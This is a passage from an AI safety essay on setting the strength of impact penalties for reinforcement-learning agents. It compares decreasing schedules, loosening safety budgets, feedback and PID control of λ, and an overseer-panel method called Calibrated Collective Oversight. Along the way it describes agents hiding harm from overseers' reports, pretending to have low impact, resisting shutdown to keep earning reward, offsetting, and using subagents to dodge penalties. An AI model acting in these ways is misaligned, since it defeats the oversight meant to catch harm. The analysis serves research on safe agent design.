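In the three-plan example, the agent is careful when λ is between 0.25 and 4. A designer who starts λ at 65 and subtracts 5 each time trains thirteen agents that do nothing, the last at λ = 5, and then a reckless one at λ = 0. A designer who starts at 64 and halves λ each time trains four agents that do nothing, at 64, 32, 16 and 8. At 4 the agent is indifferent between the careful plan and doing nothing, and at 2 it chooses the careful plan.

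Call the lower edge of the range L and the upper edge H, and suppose that the designer divides λ by s at each step. The last value above H, divided by s, must be more than H/s. If s is smaller than H/L, then H/s is larger than L, so the next value is above L and cannot have skipped the range. The designer is therefore sure to land inside the range if

s < H/L

In the example, H/L is 16, so dividing by 10 is safe, but dividing by 20 may not be. Starting from 90, dividing by 20 gives 4.5 and then 0.225, which skips the range. With subtraction, the step has to be smaller than H − L, which is 3.75 here.

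Division has an advantage over subtraction when the designer doesn't know the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the task reward by ten also multiplies H and L by ten, which changes how much is safe to subtract but leaves the largest safe divisor, H/L, the same. With division, a very high starting value also adds few steps if the range is wide, as the table shows for a designer who starts at a million times H and divides by H/L each time.

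| H/L | Reductions needed |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 5 |
| 2 | about 20 |
| 1.1 | about 145 |
| 1.01 | about 1,390 |

Division doesn't answer the objection, though, because the designer doesn't know H/L. Working it out takes four numbers, the reward and impact of the careful plan and the reward and impact of the reckless one:

H/L = (careful reward / careful impact) ÷ (extra reward of reckless plan / extra impact of reckless plan)

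TurnTrout (Alex Turner) also claims on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research, that four numbers are enough to set the impact level. But the designer would have to know something about the catastrophic plan before any agent had tried it. And for the clumsy careful plan, which earns 0.4 with impact 0.5, H/L is below 1, so no step is small enough.

### Limiting the damage from a jump

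A designer who can't rule out a jump may still be able to limit how bad it is. If the task reward can't exceed 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the agent will never choose a plan whose penalty is more than 1, so its plan can't have an impact above 1/λ. This limit is about 0.016 at λ = 64 and doubles each time λ is halved. In the three-plan example, the reckless plan has an impact of 1.0, so the agent won't choose it while λ is above 1. A designer who knew only that anything dangerous has an impact of at least 1.0 could lower λ from 64 to 2 without risking a dangerous jump, and would find the careful plan along the way.

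The essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which proposes AUP, bases its procedure on a limit of this kind. It measures impact in units of one very small action, such as running a device that uses a little energy to make one paperclip. The designer gives the agent a budget of N units. A small N corresponds to a large λ, so starting with a small N and increasing it slowly is the same as starting with a strong penalty and relaxing it. The unit lets the designer state, before turning the agent on, the largest impact it may have.

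The essay also argues that starting small guards against deception. An agent with bad goals and a large budget might pretend to have little impact, but with a small budget it can't do much harm even if it tries. Nobody knows which new plans a larger N will allow until an agent has it, so the essay recommends stopping as soon as the system is useful. It concedes a reader's objection that greedy human reasoning could lead to abuse of the scheme. In the three-plan example, the agent earns 0.8 at every λ between 0.25 and 4, so lowering λ within that range gains nothing. But a real task usually offers many plans between the careful one and the reckless one, so each reduction of λ earns a little more.

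This argument depends on the accuracy of the impact measure. If the measure gives a dangerous plan an impact of 0.01, the limit at λ = 64 permits it. The jump objection is therefore strong unless the designer trusts the measure and knows roughly how much impact is dangerous.

### Safety budgets that loosen

The closest experiments come from constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer limits the harm an agent may cause and the algorithm finds the λ that enforces the limit. The designer also specifies how harm is measured, for example as time spent in a hazardous area. The limit is called a safety budget, and a tight budget acts like a high λ.

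A limit on impact can also work where no λ does. With the clumsy careful plan, any limit between 0.5 and 1.0 permits that plan and forbids the reckless one. But the limit has to hold in every episode. If it applies only to the average, an agent with a limit of 0.5 can do nothing half the time and follow the reckless plan the other half. That earns 0.5 on average, more than the 0.4 it gets from the careful plan. A commenter suggested that a constraint would be better than a scaling factor. TurnTrout agreed that limits make it simpler to state how far a catastrophe must be from a reasonable plan, but said there are good theoretical reasons not to use them.

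In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) tested Simmer, their method of starting with a tight budget and loosening it within a run. They also let the agent see how much of its budget remained, because the right action can depend on it. An agent halfway to its goal may have enough budget left for a shortcut through a hazard if it took the safe route so far, but not if it took a risky one.

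They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets produced smaller bursts of cost, and suggested that an agent quickly learns to avoid extremely unsafe actions when the budget is small. They trained two simulated robots on three tasks each in Safety Gym, a standard set of test environments. They compared Simmer, which raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, with PID Lagrangian, a strong existing method that kept the budget at 25 throughout. The cost rate measures cost over all of training, and the return is the task reward at the end.

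| Robot and task | Return, Simmer | Return, fixed budget | Cost rate, Simmer | Cost rate, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 25.24 | 26.23 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| Point, Button | 10.36 | 10.50 | 1.83 | 2.56 |
| Point, Push | 10.27 | 10.50 | 1.77 | 2.28 |
| Car, Goal | 23.97 | 27.46 | 1.78 | 2.55 |
| Car, Button | 1.93 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 2.55 |
| Car, Push | 8.01 | 6.74 | 1.44 | 2.01 |

Simmer reduced the cost rate by 22 to 30%. The return was slightly lower on three tasks, 13% lower on one and higher on the other two, though results on several tasks varied a lot between training runs. At the end of training, the cost per episode was close to 25 for both methods on most tasks, so Simmer made training safer without making the final agent safer.

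The reduction is about what we would expect from the budgets alone. An agent that spent equal time at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25, and used up each one, would incur 30% less cost than one that used up a budget of 25 throughout. The experiment therefore shows that the agents largely kept to the tighter budgets and still learned the task, which a strong early penalty could have prevented. It doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because only the Simmer agents could see their remaining budget.

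Simmer also has two limitations that matter for agents in the real world. Sootla and colleagues found that an initial burst of violations remained, and they saw no way to remove it without further assumptions about the environment. The method also needs more training, because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies. Simmer starts at a less extreme setting than Armstrong and Levinstein's dial. Its designers assume that the agent can do the task at every budget in the schedule, and they know the final budget in advance, so they never have to search for the point at which an idle agent begins to act.

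Newer methods often tighten the budget instead. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) starts the budget at the agent's current level of cost and shrinks it smoothly to the target, because enforcing the target immediately leads to sharp spikes in cost early in training and makes λ swing up and down. *Safety Modulation*, whose loose early limit helped its agent learn, adds that the network that predicts future costs is inaccurate early in training, so a strict limit can penalize the agent for harm it would not have caused. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) keeps the budget as close to the final one as it can while the agent still gets enough reward signal to improve.

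Some of the apparent conflict between these methods and Simmer comes from different goals. A designer who cares only about the final agent can accept violations early in training, and so gains little from starting with a tight budget and loosening it. Sootla and colleagues start with a tight budget because they want to reduce violations during training. There is little evidence for either approach. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for safe agents that see through a camera, reports that little research combines safe reinforcement learning with a gradual curriculum. It found that agents avoided excessive caution when they practiced on easier levels first, which suggests that a designer could make the task easier at the start instead of changing the penalty.

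An agent whose budget is too tight can still cause harm while accomplishing little. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same cost limit of 20 to several simulated tasks. One standard method earned 23.5 on the Goal task but only 1.8 on Push and 2.6 on Button, and every method did about as badly on those two. Most of the agents still incurred a cost of around 20 or more while accomplishing almost nothing, so a designer who is waiting for useful work to appear can't assume that useless agents are harmless. The limit at which useful work appears also differs between tasks, so the designer may have to repeat the search for each new task.

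### Trials in simulation and in the world

In a simulator, the order of the trials hardly matters, because a designer who sees the agent act recklessly at λ = 0.1 can reset the simulator and try a higher value. In the three-plan example, a designer who has seen the agent do nothing at 64 and act recklessly at 0.1 could try the geometric midpoint, about 2.5, and find the careful plan on the third trial. Starting strong has no advantage here, and the designer can measure both ends of the range. But a simulator can reveal only the kinds of harm that its designers built into it, and the range may have different ends in the real world, where rewards and impacts differ.

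In real-world trials, a reckless agent does real damage, so the order of the trials matters a great deal, but the designer learns little from the early ones. If an agent does nothing at λ = 8, the upper edge is below 8, but the lower edge could be 0.25 or 7.9. From further idle agents, the designer learns more about the upper edge and nothing more about the lower one, so a long run of harmless trials is no evidence that the next step is safe. The designer learns about the lower edge only when an agent acts, and then only if any harm is visible soon enough to connect with the trial.

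Each trial also takes time, especially if λ affects what the agent learns and the designer has to retrain it for every new value. The essay *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* says competition would push developers to cut, among other things, the training time needed to start cautiously and relax slowly. They could save time by starting with a lower λ or taking larger steps, but either would increase the risk of skipping the safe range.

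## The case for letting measured harm set the strength

A timetable changes λ at times the designer chose in advance, regardless of what the agent has learned by then. If the penalty is rising, an agent that improves faster than expected can become too capable for it to restrain. If the penalty is falling, a long series of agents that do nothing doesn't show the designer when to stop lowering it. Supporters of feedback would replace the timetable with a simple rule. The designer sets a tolerated level of harm, and the rule raises λ when measured harm exceeds that level and lowers λ when harm stays below it.

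The best argument for letting measured harm set the penalty's strength, λ, is that designers can reason about how much harm to tolerate but can't interpret λ without knowing the task and its units. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight simulated tasks with 25 constant values of λ between 0.1 and 10. The value that met a given limit on harm differed between tasks and changed when they moved the limit.

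### From a limit on harm to a rule for λ

The rule comes from constrained reinforcement learning. Write J(π) for the task reward that a policy π earns on average, J_C(π) for the harm it causes on average (usually called its cost), and d for the limit. The designer wants the policy with the highest J(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. The standard method combines reward and limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

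L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The agent chooses π to make L large, and the algorithm chooses λ ≥ 0 to make L small. For any given λ, the agent faces an ordinary penalty of λ times its cost, because λd is the same for every policy. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and a higher λ makes L smaller. If the policy stays under the limit, a lower λ does. A small step in the right direction gives the update

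λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is the step size. The "max" keeps λ from going negative, which would reward harm. The steps have to be small because L is a straight line in λ for any one policy. As *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the exact minimum therefore lies at one end of the permitted range, so an algorithm that went straight to it would switch λ between its lowest and highest values. That paper adds a quadratic term, which makes λ respond smoothly.

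*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. At the best solution, λ is the extra task reward the agent could earn per unit if the designer loosened the limit slightly. Suppose the limit in the three-plan example applies to average impact. When the limit is below 0.2, the agent divides its time between doing nothing and the careful plan, and each extra unit of permitted impact adds 4 units of reward. Between 0.2 and 1.0, it divides its time between the careful and reckless plans, and each extra unit adds only 0.25. These two values bound the usable range of λ, and at a limit of exactly 0.2, any λ between them keeps the agent careful.

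The update can also follow the usable range as it moves, without the designer having to measure the agent's skill. For the beginner whose attempts succeed with probability p, the range runs from 0.25p to 4p. Suppose the limit is 0.2, η is 0.1, and λ starts at 0 when p is 0.05. The agent picks the reckless plan, whose impact is 0.8 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.08. This is within the range, so the agent switches to the careful plan, which has exactly the permitted impact, and λ stays at 0.08. Once p exceeds 0.32, that λ is too weak, so the agent acts recklessly again and λ rises to 0.16. By the end of training, λ has reached 0.32 after four reckless episodes.

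Feedback can also undo a collapse into inaction. With η = 0.5, the first reckless episode would raise λ to 0.4 and the beginner would stop trying. But an idle agent has no impact, so λ would fall by 0.1 at each update, and the beginner would return to the careful plan at 0.1. A constant penalty that is too strong offers no such way back. (A real agent may need longer to resume the task, since its policy changes only gradually.)

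The example works this well because the limit equals the careful plan's impact. If the designer set the limit at 0.3 instead, λ would fall during careful episodes until the reckless plan became attractive, and a skilled agent would choose that plan about one time in eight. With a limit of 0.1, λ would rise to 4 and the agent would do nothing half the time. The designer still has to know roughly how much impact careful work requires, though this is easier to estimate than λ.

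Feedback can make λ rise or fall over training. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), λ grew. The agent at first met power demand but broke its temperature limits. It then learned to stay within them, and ended with fewer and smaller violations than agents with constant penalties. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), λ on average peaked within the first three episodes of most tasks and then declined slowly. But that method capped λ, and its designers set the cap by trying eight constant values in each environment, the kind of search that feedback is supposed to make unnecessary.

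### Why λ lags and oscillates

Under this update, λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past violations, as long as it stays above zero. Engineers call this integral control, and it reacts late. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent's cost falls from 45 to 35 to 25. λ keeps rising until the cost reaches 25, so the penalty is strongest just when the violation ends. The penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, and λ begins to fall only afterwards. When the cost climbs back to 25, λ is at its lowest, and the next violation begins.

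Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced these swings to the equations of learning. Following an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988, they combined the update of the policy with the update of λ:

ẍ + Aẋ + ηg∇g = 0

Here x stands for the policy's parameters, and the dots mark their speed and acceleration during training. g is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, and ∇g is the direction of parameter change that increases g fastest. The equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back to the limit, and A acts as friction. If the friction is weak, the policy repeatedly swings past the limit.

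In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues saw cost overshoot or oscillate in most environments. A larger η made the swings smaller and shorter, but eventually lowered the reward, because noise in the measured cost threw λ from one extreme to the other. Their remedy was a PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

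Δ is the current violation, I is the running total of violations, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The designer sets the three weights. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary update. The proportional term strengthens the penalty as soon as a violation occurs and removes that increase when the violation ends. The derivative term responds to rising cost even while the agent is under its limit. In the experiments, the proportional term damped most of the oscillation with little loss of reward, and the derivative term prevented overshoot.

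The weights also need tuning. *CSPO* (2026) lists the extra settings as a drawback of the method. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control on a task with several limits and found that cost followed the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the delay differently, by learning a separate λ for each state and adding a second penalty that responds to violations immediately, before λ catches up. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses the shrinking budget discussed earlier, but it also estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than λ and corrects for it. It reports up to 74% fewer violations than earlier methods. Because the shrinking budget is itself a timetable, this result comes from combining a timetable with adjustment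 to measured harm.

The usual proofs that λ converges offer less reassurance than their frequent citation suggests, because they assume that λ changes much more slowly than the policy. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, checked the default settings of three widely used code libraries and found the reverse, with step sizes for λ 117 to 167 times those for the policy. Designers have a practical reason to avoid a slow λ, which leaves violations uncorrected for a long time, but a fast one makes oscillation possible. Baelde shows, in a simplified linear model, that the swings can grow if conditions vary in a regular cycle and the policy learns from an estimate of cost that differs from the measurements used to update λ. All three libraries use two such signals by default.

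### Feedback against the best constant

Spoor and colleagues provide the broadest comparison between feedback and a constant penalty. They used eight tasks with two limits each. In every case, they trained ten agents with the ordinary update, with a PID controller, and with the constant λ that had come closest to the limit in their earlier sweep. The table counts the 16 combinations of task and limit.

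| How λ was set | Average cost within the limit | Highest reward among methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 9 | 2 |
| Ordinary update | 12 | 7 |
| PID controller | 9 | 6 |

In the one remaining case, no method stayed within the limit. Feedback therefore did at least as well as a constant that had taken 250 training runs per task to find. Neither form of feedback was reliably better, but Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of PID weights, with no derivative term, so a better-tuned controller might have done better. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, the PID agents earned more than three times the reward of the others, but only because they exceeded the limit, reaching 27.

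Individual agents varied widely around these averages. Spoor and colleagues warn that a method that respects the limit on average can still produce agents that break it, and they ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

A designer who uses feedback still has to choose the initial λ. According to the *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, a large initial λ or step size risks low reward, while small values risk constraint violations.

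### Calibrated Collective Oversight

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati brought feedback to a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation. Under their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, an agent that is at work, not in training, proposes several actions at each step and gives each a utility score U(s, a). One candidate is always a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. A panel of overseers then scores every candidate, and the penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline:

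Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

In AUP, the scores qᵢ are Q-values for auxiliary rewards. Here they can come from anything that produces a number, including a weaker language model. The method takes the action with the highest U − λΔ and chooses the baseline if there is a tie. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

The target α is the average loss the designer will tolerate. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless actions offset one harmful action. The loss is separate from the penalty because it measures what an action did, whereas overseers judge the action before it happens.

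Once λ reaches the upper edge of the usable range, written λ̄ here (4 in the three-plan example), the agent always takes the baseline action. The method assumes that the baseline never causes a loss, so Overman and Bayati can prove that harm stays under control. Adding up all the updates over n actions and rearranging gives an exact identity:

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηn)

The average can exceed the target by much only if λ has risen a lot. But λ can never rise above λ̄ + η, because past λ̄ the agent takes the baseline action, the loss is zero, and λ falls again. Therefore

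average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the initial value, which must be no higher than λ̄ + η. The proof makes no assumption about how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

### What the bound implies about the starting value

With λ̄ = 4 and η = 0.1, the last term of the bound, which is the most by which average loss can exceed the target, takes these values:

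| Initial λ | After 100 actions | After 1,000 actions | After 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.041 | 0.0041 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

An agent that starts with a weak penalty can therefore take up to 40 more harmful actions than one that starts at the threshold. This bound stays the same however long the agent works, although the average per action falls as the agent takes more actions. That much extra harm may be acceptable in a simulator, but for an agent that handles real money or real patients, the bound supports starting with a strong penalty.

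An agent can do almost as much harm as the bound allows. Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take a harmful action, and it prefers the harmful action until λ reaches 4. With α = 0.05 and λ starting at 0, it takes the harmful action 43 times in a row and 45 times in the first 100 steps, while the bound allows 46. Overman and Bayati use an example of this kind to show that no analysis could improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

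An agent with a good alternative does much better. Suppose that in the three-plan example the reckless plan has a loss of 1 and the others have none. If λ starts at 0, the agent chooses the reckless plan three times, which raises λ to 0.285, and then switches to the careful plan. In the first hundred actions, it chooses the reckless plan eight times. If λ starts at 4 instead, the agent soon begins choosing the careful plan and causes no harm for about 750 actions.

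After that, λ has drifted down to 0.25 and the agent is reckless once in every twenty actions, just as it is after a weak start. The rule keeps lowering λ as long as harm stays below the target, so it stops only at the lower edge of the usable range, where harm appears. Armstrong and Levinstein objected that relaxing a penalty could jump past the usable range. Steps of 0.005 are far too small to skip a range this wide, but the rule still passes through it without stopping.

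Setting α to zero would prevent the drift, since λ could then only rise. In the example, three reckless actions would take λ to 0.3, and the agent would be careful from then on. But most kinds of useful work occasionally go wrong, and because every accident would raise λ permanently, the agent would eventually do nothing.

The quality of the overseers determines how high λ must go. Let B be the largest utility advantage that any action has over the baseline, and κ the smallest penalty that the overseers give to any harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the agent causes no loss when λ ≥ B/κ. In the three-plan example, both are 1, so λ = 1 is enough. Using 1 instead of 4 reduces the worst-case excess after 100 actions from 0.41 to 0.11. If the overseers barely noticed the harmful action and κ were 0.01, λ might have to reach 100. More capable agents can also raise the threshold, because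 they find actions with a larger advantage.

### Tests of Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions for their value in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games don't let players do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted violations beyond that minimum. λ started at 0 and η was 0.1. They ran each setting ten times, for 100 steps each time.

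| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | *Pendragon Rising*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% led to harmful outcomes in 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0% of cases.

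The close match between targets and results is weak evidence that the overseers are good, because by the identity above, the average loss must approach α whenever λ stays within bounds, however poor they are. Reward is more informative, because good overseers let the agent keep more of it at the same level of harm. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the loosest target did not reduce reward, but the unpenalized agent was not far above that target. In *Pendragon Rising*, the 10% target cut violations by 73% and reward by 24%. The zeros in the first row follow from the definition of the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, so any it failed to recognise are missing from every row.

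A gridworld experiment compares feedback with a constant λ. An agent crosses a 10 × 12 grid with eight species of animals, which are plentiful in summer and sparse in winter, and harms any animals in the cells it enters. The overseers are Q-values for harm to each species, so the penalty is essentially AUP's. With a constant λ of 0.2, the agent harmed animals on 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62. With feedback and a target of 22.5%, it harmed animals on 22.9% of steps and earned 70.

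Overman and Bayati also followed both agents for 70 steps in each season.

| Season | λ | Animals harmed | Cells visited | Longest wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | constant | 88 | 34 | 24 |
| Summer | feedback | 61 | 24 | 14 |
| Winter | constant | 19 | 19 | 33 |
| Winter | feedback | 55 | 36 | 12 |

Feedback made the agent safer in summer and more active in winter, which no constant penalty strength could do. Yet the agent harmed slightly more animals across the two seasons, 116 compared with 107. The loss recorded only whether a step harmed anything, so a step that harmed ten animals counted the same as a step that harmed one. Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm a reasonable trade for more exploration. A designer who cared about the number of animals harmed would need a loss that counted them.

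### Missing, late and rare harm

Feedback requires someone or something to observe the harm. Overman and Bayati show that their bound can allow for some flaws in the reports. If reports arrive up to D actions late, the bound after n actions rises by D/n, so a delay of 50 actions adds 0.5 after 100 actions but only 0.005 after 10,000. Random errors in the reports also average out, but with a systematic error, such as underestimating every loss by 0.03, the true average can stay 0.03 above the target forever. An agent that benefits from hiding harm has a reason to produce such errors. They acknowledge that in many real settings, reliable reports of harm are rare, or the reports come from a judge that makes mistakes.

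The assumption that the baseline is harmless can also fail, as it does for a self-driving car. A high λ would then lead to harm, the update would raise λ further, and the agent would favor the harmful baseline even more strongly.

The average cost can also fall while the worst episodes get worse. *Saute RL* (2022) recorded costs during training on a Safety Gym task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. The average cost was 19.9 with no penalty and 13.7 with PID control, but the cost exceeded in one episode out of a hundred rose from 68 to 83. The paper's method, which shows the agent how much of its safety budget remains, kept the average at 0.2.

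Overman and Bayati accept that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend separate monitoring of individual actions. A target of 1% permits 10,000 losses in a million actions, and a catastrophe raises λ no more than any other loss of 1. That increase may come too late to matter. The rule also keeps lowering λ while no losses occur. Suppose that the reckless plan in the three-plan example were catastrophic. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.1, λ would fall from 4 to 0.25 over 3,750 actions without a loss, and soon afterwards the agent would choose the catastrophic plan. A minimum λ would prevent this, but to set it the designer would have to know the lower end of the usable range.

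## The case that no schedule can rescue a poor impact measure

Every schedule for λ works by making plans with a high measured impact more or less attractive. This prevents harm only if harmful plans have a higher measured impact than harmless ones. If they don't, the designer should fix the measure before adjusting the schedule.

Suppose that in the three-plan example the measure leaves out most of the reckless plan's damage and gives that plan an impact of 0.2, the same as the careful plan's. The reckless plan then scores higher than the careful one at every λ. The agent chooses the reckless plan until λ reaches 5, and above that it does nothing. A schedule can therefore change only when the agent switches from the reckless plan to doing nothing.

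A larger error can make a strong penalty worse than a weak one. Suppose the measure is right about the first three plans, but a fourth, harmful plan earns 0.7 and has a measured impact of zero.

| λ | Careful plan | Reckless plan | Unmeasured harmful plan | The agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.70 | reckless |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 | careful |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | careful and unmeasured tie |
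| 4 | 0.00 | −3.00 | 0.70 | unmeasured |
| 64 | −12.00 | −63.00 | 0.70 | unmeasured |

The upper end of the usable range of λ falls from 4 to 0.5. Doing nothing scores 0 and some other plan always scores more, so the agent never stays idle, however high λ is. Starting with a strong penalty is therefore no longer cautious, because a designer who starts at λ = 64 and expects a harmless, idle agent gets the harmful plan at once.

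This arithmetic assumes that the agent finds its best plan. A less capable agent might never discover the fourth plan, and a schedule could affect whether it does.

### Harmless and toxic waste

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Several reactions make the same product, but some release harmless waste, such as oxygen, and others release poison. The system receives a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of its waste. Lindner and colleagues argue that tuning λ, the penalty's weight, gives no satisfactory result, because the plant shuts down at high values and may release poison at lower ones.

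Raising λ can even cause the poisoning. Suppose the clean reaction earns 1.1 and releases 0.5 units of oxygen, while the toxic one earns 1.0 and releases 0.1 units of poison. With λ below 0.25, the system picks the clean reaction because it earns more. Between 0.25 and 10 it picks the toxic one, and above 10 it stops production.

The penalty also discourages good side effects. If the system found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, a penalty on all change would give it a reason not to use it.

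A designer could build a judgment of which changes are bad into the measure, for instance by choosing AUP's auxiliary rewards to reflect what people value. This requires the designer to specify those values, which an impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Naiff and Goel reply that impact should be easier to specify than value. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large change. If they disagree about impact too, the designer can use the highest estimate.

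### A penalty that caused interference

In SafeLife's experiments, an impact penalty backfired. Wainwright and Eckersley penalized differences between the board and its starting state, and some of their levels contain spawners, which create new yellow cells at random. An agent on these levels loses λ whenever a new cell appears, even if it has done nothing, and gets λ back when it removes the cell. On the removal task, where the agent is supposed to remove red cells, removing a new yellow cell therefore earns half as much reward as removing a red one at λ = 0.5, and the same reward at λ = 1.0.

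The table shows results for the removal task on levels with spawners. A side-effect score of about 0.1 for the yellow cells is noise, because the patterns change at random anyway.

| Maximum λ | Task score | Average steps per level | Side effects on green cells | Side effects on yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
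| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At λ = 0.5, disruption of the yellow patterns rose tenfold, while damage to the fragile green ones fell only slightly. The agent still did most of its task but stayed on each level for nearly the full 1,000 steps, as we would expect if it had begun earning reward by clearing new growth. Wainwright and Eckersley give the same explanation for the damage, and add that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new patterns. At λ = 1.5, the yellow patterns were safe again, but only because the agent had almost stopped doing its task. None of the penalties they tested produced an agent that did the task and left the yellow patterns alone.

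The effect was weaker on the creation task. Yellow side effects stayed at the noise level up to λ = 1.0 and reached 0.27 at 1.5, by which point the task score had fallen from 0.48 to 0.03. On a third task, in which the agent only had to find the exit among changing patterns, a λ of 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage to green cells.

Each row describes one trained agent, and Wainwright and Eckersley tested no value of λ between 0 and 0.5 on the removal task. The yellow patterns also grow back, so the harm was small. But a penalty meant to prevent interference caused interference. It rewards the agent for clearing a new cell, and no schedule for λ can make it reward leaving the cell alone instead.

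Changing the measure seems to have helped more. On the creation task with spawners, Turner and colleagues' AUP agents caused far fewer side effects than unpenalized agents without earning less reward. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it does not penalize the agent for cells that would have appeared anyway. The two papers trained and evaluated their agents differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

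### Offsetting

Measuring impact against a world in which the agent never acted also removes the agent's reason to resist natural change, but it creates a new problem called offsetting. The agent undoes the results of its own earlier actions to bring the world back toward that baseline.

Lindner and colleagues use an example from Krakovna and colleagues in which a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off the belt. In the baseline world nobody lifts it and it breaks, so an intact vase counts as impact. After collecting the reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

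Suppose the reward for saving the vase is 1, saving it has an impact of 1, and putting it back where it will break costs 0.05 in effort. With a penalty weight of λ, the agent scores 1 − λ if it saves the vase and leaves it safe, and 0.95 if it saves the vase and then puts it back. It puts the vase back whenever λ is above 0.05. A designer who starts with a strong penalty and watches the reward will see the task completed on the first trial, although the vase is about to break.

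The stepwise baseline that AUP uses solves this problem. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as a new impact. But some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the measure counts future effects, opening the door incurs a penalty for the broken vase, and closing the door afterward doesn't cancel that penalty. Under a measure such as AUP, which penalizes gains as well as losses, closing the door could incur a second penalty, because it changes what would happen if the agent did nothing. A higher λ would then make the agent less likely to close it.

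Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays completed, so that it has a reason to keep the vase safe. Lindner and colleagues have three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for other side effects.
- Many tasks have no single state that counts as completion.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid shutdown.

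They suggest using a causal model of the task. The agent could then undo the steps it took along the way, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of success, such as an intact vase. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal state.

Naiff and Goel would allow offsetting over short periods. An agent that plans over a limited period and compares its plan with inaction over that period has a reason to close a door it opened. Undoing a change from long ago is more dangerous, because people may have come to rely on it.

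### The subagent objection

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, raised an objection to AUP that doesn't depend on λ. AUP measures what the agent itself can achieve, so the agent may be able to avoid the penalty by giving the work to another agent, called a subagent.

The factory robot from the first section, which would pay 0.4λ for taking the master key, shows how this works.

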